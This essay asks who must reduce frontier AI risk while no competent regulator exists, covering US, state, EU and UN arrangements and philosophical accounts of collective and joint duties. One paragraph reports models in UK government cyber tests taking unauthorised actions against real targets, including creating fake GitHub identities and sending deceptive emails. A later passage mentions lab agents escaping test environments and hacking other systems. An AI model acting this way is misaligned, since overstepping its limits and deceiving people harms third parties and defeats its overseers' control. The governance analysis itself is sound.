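# Who Bears Responsibility for Frontier AI Risk Before Competent Institutions Exist

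## The question and the state of AI governance in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and some of what these systems can do is dangerous. People usually look to a regulator to manage dangers of this size, as with aircraft or nuclear power. No regulator yet has the powers, knowledge and geographical reach to govern frontier AI, and building one takes years. The practical question is who must do what in the meantime. AI companies, their researchers, the investors and donors who fund the work, and national governments could all reduce the risk, but each can say that the responsibility belongs to the others.

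### Frontier AI and its risks

A frontier AI model handles a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the best models of the day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". The Center considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China among the companies working on such models. Companies that develop frontier AI are often called labs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses a wider definition that includes robots built on frontier models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human intervention.

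The risks fall roughly into three groups. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when a system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. Large-scale accidents require only a fault in software that a power grid or hospital network depends on. A small example from July 2026 falls somewhere between the last two. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was running cybersecurity tests on two models when they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Among other things, the models created fake identities on the code-sharing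 site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access on purpose and had switched off some safeguards, so the episode is weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already do tangible harm. They are more reserved about catastrophes, because they think the conditions that could trigger one remain poorly understood. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they advise testing for dangerous abilities before release and setting the thresholds for action in advance, which presupposes that someone has the job of doing so.

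### Responsibility before and after the event

"Responsible" has two meanings that people easily confuse. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something is done or prevented from now on. If a storm cracks a branch that hangs over a footpath, the owner of the garden has a duty to take it down before it falls. Backward-looking responsibility is liability to blame, punishment or compensation for something that has already happened. If the branch falls on a passer-by, backward-looking responsibility concerns who is to blame and who pays the hospital bill.

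Both often fall on the same person, but not always. Say the owner is abroad and a neighbour notices the crack. The neighbour did nothing to cause it, and in most places no court would make the neighbour pay for the injury. Most people would still think the neighbour ought to ring the owner or rope off the path. That duty is moral, meaning the neighbour has it whether or not any law backs it up. The owner probably has a legal duty too, but could meet it and still fall short morally, for example by leaving the branch up until the last day the council's notice allows.

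Frontier AI already poses risks, but much of the harm that people fear most has not happened, and after a catastrophe compensation might be worth little to anyone. Blame for past conduct still matters as evidence of who can be trusted, and the prospect of liability changes behaviour in advance. But deciding who must do what from now on cannot wait for the courts, and where there is little law, it is largely a question of moral duty.

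### Five tests of competence

A competent institution is a body able to govern a given risk, and it needs five things. Authority is the legal right to make binding rules for the activity. Information means access to what developers are building, and staff who can understand it. Independence means that neither the companies it supervises nor politicians with a stake in the outcome can dictate its findings. Enforcement power is the ability to penalize breaches or stop the activity. Reach is the extent to which its rules cover the places and developers the danger can come from. For software that anyone can copy across a border, the danger can come from almost anywhere in the world.

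An institution may be competent to handle one risk but not another. A data-protection office, for example, may deal well with a leaked customer file but have no way to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A body or rule that fails some of the tests can still be useful as an interim arrangement, meant to manage a risk until a competent institution takes over. The bodies and rules that exist in December 2026 are all interim arrangements at best.

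### Federal review in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains how it works. Federal agencies design a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. "Trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, then get the model before the public does. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence and contains no penalty for declining, although Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

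In early August officials presented the finished procedure to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, and the administration declined to publish it. According to Nolan's sources, it applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but nobody has clearly defined either phrase. Various officials conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. The procedure appears not to cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, even though the models that worry US officials most include open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

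The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, also gives the government information about unreleased models that it could not get from outside. Before the June order, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release, and it renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

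Whether it can interpret them is less clear. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined an OpenAI proposal to make CAISI's evaluations compulsory. Khan found that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The government also lacks the model access, methods and talent that a frontier evaluation needs. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies whose models it would evaluate. That would bring in knowledge quickly but make CAISI somewhat less independent. CAISI's independence from politics is also uncertain. Axios noted that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly left under pressure after four days as its director.

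### Is it already a licensing system?

On paper, federal review is voluntary and has neither authority nor enforcement power, but some critics think it is not really voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress points to what the administration did in the weeks after the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to both. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center concludes that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that this amounts to licensing. Across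 the political divide, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also described a "de facto licensing regime", in remarks that Nolan quotes.

This is good evidence that the government can hold back a model when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it has a system for doing so. The events involve only two companies over about a month, and the claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is a plausible inference. Open-weight developers apparently don't need anyone's approval.

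If the Center is nevertheless right, the federal government has more enforcement power than the order states, and therefore a larger share of the responsibility for what reaches the public. That would not make it competent. The Center says no statute explicitly grants this power. A president could use it in secret to hold up one company's model while letting a favoured rival's go ahead, so the government would do worse on the independence test than a weak but honest regulator. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the lack of procedure. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

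### State laws, Europe and the United Nations

Binding rules for American labs come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

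State officials have the authority to apply these laws without the labs' consent, but the penalties are small and oversight depends on documents the labs write. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the New York law covers. OpenAI's blueprint would turn the three state laws into a federal one. Khan objects that the lab would write the safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact, and that an auditor who checked the lab against its own framework would not catch what the lab had left out. Much the same concern applies to the state laws.

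The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act places mandatory obligations on providers of general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that want European customers, but they may not cover what happens inside a lab before a model goes on sale. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). The Commission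 may soon test that argument, since it plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg.

Two other public bodies study AI but do not regulate it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than that of its American counterpart, but labs take part by choice. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess research for governments. The panel covers AI worldwide but cannot make rules, inspect labs or punish anyone.

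The table grades each arrangement on the five tests. The grades are judgements, and those for independence are the most open to dispute.

| | Authority | Information | Independence | Enforcement | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Fails: voluntary, no statute | Partly passes | Fails | Disputed: none on paper, export controls in practice | Fails: omits open-weight and foreign models |
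| State laws | Pass | Partly pass: labs write the reports | Pass | Partly pass: low fines | Fail |
| EU AI Act | Passes | Partly passes: powers new and little used | Passes | Passes | Partly passes: providers on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fails | Partly passes: depends on labs' consent | Partly passes | Fails | Fails |
| UN scientific panel | Fails | Partly passes: no access inside labs | Passes | Fails | Passes |

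More staff and money in Brussels or Washington could improve most of these grades, but not those for reach. Reach depends on connections between countries, and most countries have little governance capacity to connect. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had some institutions in place but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

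### The bills in Congress

Congress could give the federal government the authority it lacks, and in September several senators tried. On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. One senator's objection can stop a bill under that procedure (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026), and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Labs would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72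 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Such a board would have had authority, better information and some enforcement power, but it would have added little reach, and its place inside a cabinet department would have left its independence in doubt. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against haste in a race with China. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii and a co-sponsor, doubted that companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. The same day, technology executives signed a statement of voluntary commitments with the president at the White House.

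Warner's bill was the only frontier-safety bill the Senate blocked that day. About two weeks earlier, an objection had stopped another, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, but senators expected none of the three proposals to advance (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

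A bipartisan draft looked more promising. It would have imposed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. But the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee work would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January.

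Little has changed since. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. In October the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Democrats then won the midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but without ending the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also sees support for regulation among the new members, but notes that a bill must get past a president who prefers light regulation and can veto it. Any bill that has not passed when the present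 Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

Khan's main worry about OpenAI's blueprint is that Congress could cancel state laws before a federal regime is ready to replace them, which would leave the labs answerable to neither for some years. Canceling those laws takes one sentence of legislation, but developing the evaluation methods and definitions and training the assessors that a federal regime needs will take years.

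## Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

People who worry about frontier AI often say that "we", the industry or humanity must slow down. Such statements seem to assign a duty, but it is hard to say who has it. The AI industry, for example, has no head office and has never made a decision as a group. Philosophers have argued since about 1970 over whether such a group can have duties, using examples that range from bystanders at a murder to climate change. The answer matters because, if only the industry as a whole can slow down and the industry cannot have duties, each lab might claim that it does nothing wrong by carrying on.

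### The agency objection

Wringe (2010), in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, names and then rejects the main argument against such duties. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Only an agent, meaning something that can decide and act, can have a duty.
2. The AI industry is not an agent, and neither is humanity.
3. So neither of them can have a duty to slow AI development.

One more step leads to the conclusion that nobody has a duty to slow the whole field. No single lab or person can do so, and most philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

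The agency objection is harmless when "we must" is only short for "each of us must". A duty to publish safety incidents, for example, can fall on each lab separately, because each does some good by publishing its own, whatever the others do. Slowing down may be different, because a lab that slows alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. The objection matters when, as in this case, one actor's effort achieves little unless others join in.

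Hardly anyone thinks that humanity is an agent, so the dispute is mostly about whether only agents can have duties. One reason to think that only agents can is that a statement about a duty needs an addressee, someone whose behaviour could change if they accepted it. Wringe thinks this explains why we do not assign duties to animals or very young children, who cannot deliberate well enough, or at all.

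The philosopher Stephanie Collins gives a longer argument in *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of a 2019 book. Collins argues that anything that can have duties must be able to fulfil at least one of them, and that fulfilling a duty requires doing what it demands for the reasons that make it a duty. Acting for those reasons involves a decision, and a group that is not an agent cannot make decisions, so it cannot have duties. A trained dog may be reliably gentle with children, but it does not decide to be gentle because hurting them would be wrong. In a response to critics of *Group Duties*, Collins admits that this is an inference to the best explanation and cannot be conclusive. The philosopher Olle Blomberg had asked why the difference between adults and dogs should be the ability to decide and not the ability to respond to moral reasons, which a crowd might conceivably have. Collins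 answers that the trained dog already responds to moral reasons without deciding anything.

### What makes a company or a state an agent

Companies and states can have duties even if the agency objection succeeds, because they are group agents. Peter French, who wrote influential early work on corporate responsibility, bases a company's agency on its formal decision structure, meaning the rules that settle who decides what on its behalf. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) adopts more general conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit. Under these conditions, a group agent forms views about the world, has goals, is rational, and acts, and it does all this dependably and not by accident. A government department meets these conditions, but the people in a supermarket queue do not.

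A company cannot be treated as only its members, with a "view" that is whatever most of them think. A voting paradox that Pettit has discussed as the discursive dilemma shows why. Suppose a lab's three directors must decide whether to release a model. They all accept the company's rule, which is to release a model if it has passed its safety tests and is secure against theft, and otherwise to hold it back.

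| | Passed its tests? | Secure against theft? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors are each consistent, but their majority views conflict. Two out of three think the model passed its tests and two out of three think it is secure, but two out of three oppose the release that the rule requires when both conditions are met. If the board votes on the two conditions and applies the rule, the company releases a model that most directors would have held back. If it votes directly on release, the company holds back the model even though, for each condition, a majority thinks the model meets it. So nobody can predict what the company will do from the directors' opinions without also knowing the voting procedure.

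Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, argues against Torbjörn Tännsjö's suggestion that any collection of people has beliefs and desires, namely the combined beliefs and desires of its members. Petersson replies that without a procedure for turning these attitudes into a group decision, even a complete list of them does not explain what the group does. Members of the AI industry have plenty of opinions about safety, but the industry has no such procedure.

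The procedure can be simple. For Collins, a group can be an agent even if only for a few minutes, and it can run as a dictatorship or by conversation. Each member must be committed to abide by the procedure, have some input into it, and be able to act as the group when carrying out the results. Talking to one another or belonging to the same trade is not enough.

### Five strangers and a swimmer

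Suppose five strangers on a beach see a current carrying a swimmer out to sea. Anyone who goes in alone will drown, but if all five link arms they can reach the swimmer safely. One of them also has a phone and could call the coastguard, who might or might not come in time. The five have no procedure for making decisions together, so by the agency objection they have no duty as a group to save the swimmer. No individual has that duty either, because none can do it alone. Almost everyone finds it hard to accept that this is a complete account of their duties.

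Virginia Held gave a more violent example in a 1970 article. Seven strangers are in a subway car when one of them beats and strangles another to death over several minutes. None of the other five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more together very probably could have, without serious injury. Held thinks we would blame this "random collection" for failing to act. If people have to organise before they can act, they may be at fault for failing to organise. The beachgoers would likewise be to blame if they stood and watched.

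Held's claim concerns backward-looking responsibility, but blaming a group for an omission seems to imply that it had a duty to act. Stanley Bates objected that the people in Held's examples all discuss what to do and already have at least an informal way of deciding, which would make them less random than Held supposes. Petersson asks who belongs to the group. If someone dies trapped under a girder that two people could have lifted, any two people who failed to lift it are equally involved causally. It would be unfair to blame them all, and Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly did not. It is harder to tell who belongs to "the AI industry" than to a group of five people on a beach.

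Schwenkenbecher agrees with the agency objection that a crowd has no duties, but thinks that people in a crowd can have a duty jointly. Two people can dance together, though neither can do it alone and the couple is not a third dancer. Similarly, the five beachgoers can hold one duty together, provided that they are able to act together. Each then has a conditional duty to do their part until they have reason to believe that the swimmer is safe or that too few of the others will help. They would usually have to talk to the others before they had good reason to believe that too few will help, and if persuasion might work, they must try it, within reasonable limits. Someone who has tried and failed need not attempt the rescue alone and drown, but should do the next best thing, which here is to phone the coastguard.

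Collins thinks even this much is unnecessary, and assigns every duty to a person or group that can make decisions. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins proposed that when only an organised group could do some good and no such group exists, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming one, called collectivisation duties. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. Collins's later work adds that people often do not need to be so organised. On the beach, it may be enough for one person to step into the water and hold out an arm for the next to take. Collins calls the duty to respond to others in this way a responsiveness duty.

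One objection to Collins is that this account misplaces the fault. If five people do nothing while a swimmer drowns, their main fault seems to be that they let someone die, and their failure to signal to one another seems incidental. Collins can reply that each failed in a duty whose whole purpose was to save the swimmer, and also allows that some negative attitudes towards the group may be fitting even though it had no duty. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, takes such attitudes more seriously. Wringe argues that people who could together have prevented a harm can appropriately feel collective regret, even if no agent existed that could have prevented it, so long as they could have formed one. Wringe treats this as evidence that the group had an obligation.

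### Duties addressed to the members

Wringe replies to the agency objection by separating the bearer of a duty from its addressee. After Germany's defeat in 1945, the German people arguably had a duty to hold Nazi officials legally to account, but there was no German state to do it and no private citizen can put anyone on trial. Wringe argues that the German people had the duty but that it was addressed to individual Germans, who had to help build a state with a just legal system.

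The beachgoers have no means of deciding as a group, but they could acquire one. Wringe thinks this satisfies "ought implies can", and compares them to a borrower with an empty wallet, who still has a duty to repay a loan if there is money in the bank to fetch.

Schwenkenbecher objects that this conflates the group's duty to solve the problem with each member's duty to help it do so. Nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. Wringe (2014), in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, answers that the duties are separate but that the group's duty explains the members'. Because the group has a serious duty that it cannot meet spontaneously, its members have a duty to promote, as far as they can, forms of organisation that would allow it to do so. A duty is serious (Wringe's word is "stringent") roughly when failing to meet it would lead to many significant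 violations of people's basic rights. A duty not to litter, for example, would not justify setting up a world government. Wringe complains that Collins leaves the duty to organise as a brute moral fact.

In practice this comes close to Collins's position. The two views differ mainly over what explains the members' duties. Collins holds that the value of a rescue and the group's ability to perform it are enough to explain them, without assuming that the group itself has a duty.

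Holly Lawford-Smith is sceptical of duties for unorganised groups, and thinks a group should not be treated as able to do everything it could do if it were organised. As Wringe reports the argument, the German army could have brought Hitler down if it had organised itself, but since that was not practically possible, it lacked the ability and was not to blame for failing. Wringe replies that the army was to blame as an institution, because its structure and ethos helped to explain its behaviour. This may be right about an army, which has a chain of command and shared training, but it does not help much with the five strangers or the whole AI industry, which have no institutional ethos to blame.

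The best reply to Lawford-Smith is that the strangers can easily organise. *Distributing Collective Obligation* turns this into a condition. It holds that an unorganised group can have a duty if each member ought to be ready to do their part and that readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. Hans Bernhard Schmid puts more weight on knowledge, arguing that strangers, organised or not, can be jointly to blame when they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The strangers on the beach meet both conditions.

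### Five labs

Suppose five labs lead the field. If all five slow down, safety research has time to catch up, but if even one carries on, it takes the lead and the others' restraint achieves nothing. This simplifies the real situation, since a leading lab might gain some time by slowing alone, and more than five companies work at or near the frontier. But many people in the industry reason as if something like this were true.

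In some ways the labs are better placed than the strangers. There are only five of them, each is already an agent with a board and a chief executive, and they know how to reach one another. They could also form a common goal. Schwenkenbecher thinks joint action works best in small to medium groups and denies that all of humanity can hold a joint duty, mainly because people scattered across the planet cannot form such a goal.

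The labs may not want to work together. People forming a chain to rescue a swimmer share a goal, and each can feel whether the next person is holding on, whereas the labs want to beat one another and cannot easily see what their rivals are training. Collins distinguishes mere "combinations" of people from "coalitions", whose members all know that each has a certain goal and is disposed to work with the others towards it. Two riders whose friend falls from a horse can become a coalition by exchanging a worried glance. Five competing labs are still a combination, even if all of them say they care about safety, because none can count on the others to work with it.

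This makes Schwenkenbecher's conditional duty look rather convenient for the labs. Each lab can say that it expects the other four to carry on, so its own duty to slow has ended. If they all say so, they have a joint duty that none of them has to act on. Schwenkenbecher recognises this danger and requires each to try to persuade the others, but conditional promises alone may not be enough. Suppose Lab A promises to slow if Lab B does, and B promises to slow if A does. If neither goes first, both can keep their promises without ever slowing.

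Schwenkenbecher adopts a solution from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each lab adds a second promise: "I will slow if you are committed to slowing when I do." Lab A has already made that commitment, so B's second promise obliges B to slow. Once B slows, A's original promise obliges A to slow as well. Schwenkenbecher thinks anyone who offers less than this fails in their duty to make the joint outcome possible.

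This removes the deadlock about who goes first, but it does not make the promises believable. Each lab would still need to know that the others had slowed, and all five would have to agree on what slowing meant, even though Khan found that the field has no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. These problems are a good reason to form an organisation with inspectors, as a collectivisation duty would require.

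Schwenkenbecher points out that the founders of an organisation cannot guarantee what it will do, since a new group agent makes its own decisions. Five labs might set up a council to slow development, and the council might then decide to do something else. The labs' duty can only be to create it with the right purpose. Wringe raises another problem, this time for Collins. On Collins's account, a member who is no longer committed to the procedure is no longer a member, and so loses the duties of membership. Wringe objects that a duty that disappears when one refuses to perform it "isn't much of a duty". Collins calls the worry fair and replies that someone who leaves may still have ordinary duties to rejoin, to press the group from outside or to pursue its aim independently. Leaving an agreement to slow down would not release a lab from any such duties.

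Competition is a weak excuse for the five companies not to slow down together, because they can arrange a meeting and the obstacle is largely their own unwillingness. The beachgoers, likewise, could not excuse themselves by saying that none of them wanted to go into the water. A sceptic like Lawford-Smith could say that competition makes it practically impossible for the five to organise, so they have no duty to slow down together. That might be true of thousands of developers around the world who share open-weight models. The five companies would have a better case if a law or a government prevented them from agreeing.

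### The problem of many hands

Even when a group is clearly an agent, it can be hard to find anyone in it who is responsible for what it does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that no one seems responsible for the result. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, describes the problem as a gap in responsibility, where the group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

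Suppose a lab releases a model that helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers. The evaluator ran every test on the list, and the colleague who wrote the list covered the attacks known at the time. A manager cut the testing short to meet a launch date that somebody else had chosen, and the executive who approved the release read a summary that left out the doubts. Each of them was at most a little careless, and the harm is out of proportion to any one person's carelessness.

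The lab has a decision procedure and can certainly have duties, so the agency objection does not explain this case. The problem of many hands is that, even after an agent with a duty has been identified, someone must still divide that duty among people who each know part of the situation and control part of the result. The same difficulty arises between organisations when a lab, its investors and a government each contribute to a danger that none of them intended.

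When many people contribute to a harm, it is probably harder to say who is to blame afterwards than who had a duty beforehand. Collins argues that whenever an organised group has a duty, at least one member has a duty to use their role so that the group fulfils it. Some philosophers think a group can be to blame even when no member is, but even if they are right, someone may still have had a duty to act beforehand. Petersson thinks a group's members need not escape blame, because a member can be "co-responsible" for what the group did without having intentionally made a difference to the result.

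It may be impossible to say after an accident whose fault a missing test was, but before the release the lab can name a person who must check for missing tests and can delay the launch if there are any.

### What a lab or a person should do tomorrow

A lab that accepts almost any of these views should begin by telling its rivals that it will slow down if they do, and on what terms. Following Collins, it would also propose a body that could decide for all five labs, and commit in advance to following that body's decisions if the others did the same. On Schwenkenbecher's view, it would also make Goodin's second promise and try to persuade the labs that hesitate. Wringe would ask it to promote whatever organisation could do the job, which might mean several bodies instead of one, or a public regulator instead of an association of companies. If Held is right, a lab that waits for someone else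 to organise the group can't later use the lack of organisation as an excuse. Even a lab that agreed with Lawford-Smith would keep its ordinary duties about its own conduct, such as not releasing a model it knows to be dangerous.

The differences matter if the rivals refuse. For Schwenkenbecher, the lab then no longer has a duty to slow down as its part of a joint effort, but it should look for its own equivalent of phoning the coastguard, such as giving government testers early access to its models. Collins thinks that a lab facing utterly unwilling rivals may have no duty to keep signalling its willingness if that requires any sacrifice. If it requires none, the lab should still signal, because its rivals will then know that "the failure is theirs alone". Wringe's duty to promote organisation does not depend in the same way on the rivals' answer, since the lab could still work with governments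 towards rules that bind companies which would never agree to slow down voluntarily.

A person inside a lab can start with the company's own procedure. On Collins's view, an engineer who thinks a model needs more testing should raise this with whoever decides on the release, and a director should get it onto the board's agenda. Someone outside the labs has no such role, but can join or help to start an organisation that presses for one of the missing institutions. Schwenkenbecher thinks that those best able to start joint action have the most stringent duty to do so. A chief executive who could telephone the other four tomorrow therefore bears more responsibility than a junior engineer who could not reach any of them.

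## Principles for dividing the burden

Someone may have a duty to reduce a danger because they are able to, because they created it, because they profit from it, because they took on the job of preventing it, or because the likely victims depend on them. These reasons often apply to different people.

Suppose a rusting tank of solvent stands on a hill above a village and will probably burst this winter. A dye company filled it, and a landowner collects rent for the site. A farmer nearby has the only pump that could empty it. The county employs an inspector to check such tanks. If the tank bursts, only the keeper of the village well can close the well before the solvent gets in. All five have some reason to act, but it is not obvious how they should divide the work and the cost.

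### Contribution

An actor who creates or increases a risk has a duty to reduce it. The dye company should empty the tank because it put the solvent there. With frontier AI, causal contribution places this duty first on the labs, which train the models, and then on the investors who pay for the training.

An example from Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, counts against a lab excusing itself on the grounds that a rival would build much the same model a few months later. Alice and Helen each light a fire, the fires join, and Tony's house burns down. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, but both women are liable for the damage. On one legal test, each fire counts as a cause because it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to destroy the house. The example is about liability after the event, but Alice could hardly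 have said beforehand that she was free to light her fire because Helen was about to light another. A lab has a better argument if its presence makes the outcome safer, perhaps because the rival that would replace it takes less care, but it needs evidence for that claim.

Assigning duties by contribution can spread them very widely. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription adds a little to a lab's revenue, and so perhaps to its next model. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr 2020) discusses a similar case, buying shoes made in abusive conditions. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré call something a cause only if it stands out among the conditions for an outcome, for instance because it is unusual or intentional. A single purchase does not stand out in this way. On David Lewis's theory, anything that influences how or when the outcome occurs can be a cause,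 so the purchase may be one.

The same principle can leave nobody with a duty. The dye company may have gone bankrupt while the tank is still there. Likewise, a lab may close after thousands of people have downloaded its model.

### Benefit

The landowner did not fill the tank but makes money from it. The philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who benefit from an injustice can owe something to its victims. Most of the harm people fear from frontier AI has not happened, so the principle has to be stretched to say that those who stand to gain from taking a risk should help protect the people who would lose. That gives investors, and employees who own shares, a larger duty than their causal role alone would.

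Benefit is a poor guide to who should act. An investor who financed a reckless lab and lost the whole investment has gained nothing, while a patient saved by an AI-designed drug has gained a great deal, yet almost nobody would give the patient the heavier duty. Those who benefit may also not know how to reduce the risk. Benefit is a better reason for sharing the cost, since those who took the profits can usually afford to give some back.

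### Capacity

An actor who can reduce a serious risk without unreasonable sacrifice has some duty to do so, whatever its part in creating the risk. Gunnemyr imagines a community of scientists who have lived for years cut off from the world economy and develop an effective way to reduce the harm done in garment factories. They did not cause the harm and gained nothing from it, but it would seem wrong for them to keep the method to themselves.

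Suppose a dye company is responsible for a tank that needs pumping out, but a farmer is better able to do it. Dividing the burden by capacity alone would be unfair to the farmer, who would do all the work while the company did none. The sensible solution is for the farmer to pump out the tank now and bill the company. Capacity is a better guide to who should act than to who should pay.

Actors can also reduce their own capacity. The farmer could sell the pump, and a lab could dissolve its safety team and then claim that it has nobody who can study the risk. To prevent this, the duty has to cover abilities an actor could reasonably keep or acquire. The kind of capacity matters too, since a lab usually understands its models better than any ministry does but cannot pass a law.

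### Roles, promises and vulnerability

The inspector's duty comes from the job and would remain even if others knew more about tanks. Similarly, a lab that publicly commits to testing each model for dangerous abilities before release has a duty to run those tests, even if its rivals have promised nothing. Roles and promises also settle who must do what, which contribution and capacity seldom do.

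Robert Goodin explains many special duties as general duties that have been assigned to particular people. If everyone on a beach rushes in to save a swimmer, they may get in one another's way, and if each waits for someone else, the swimmer drowns. Appointing a lifeguard solves both problems. The lifeguard takes over a duty that everyone had, and if the lifeguard falls asleep, the duty returns to the other people on the beach. No institution is yet competent to take on this role for frontier AI, so on Goodin's account the duty to prevent a catastrophe remains with everyone who could help.

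If duties came only from roles and promises, a lab could escape them by promising nothing, and the most conscientious lab would probably end up with the most duties. A deeper principle in Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) avoids this. Goodin argues that duties to children, patients and clients, and even the duty to keep a promise, come from the vulnerability of the people who depend on us. The more one actor's choices can affect someone's interests, the stronger that actor's duty to protect those interests.

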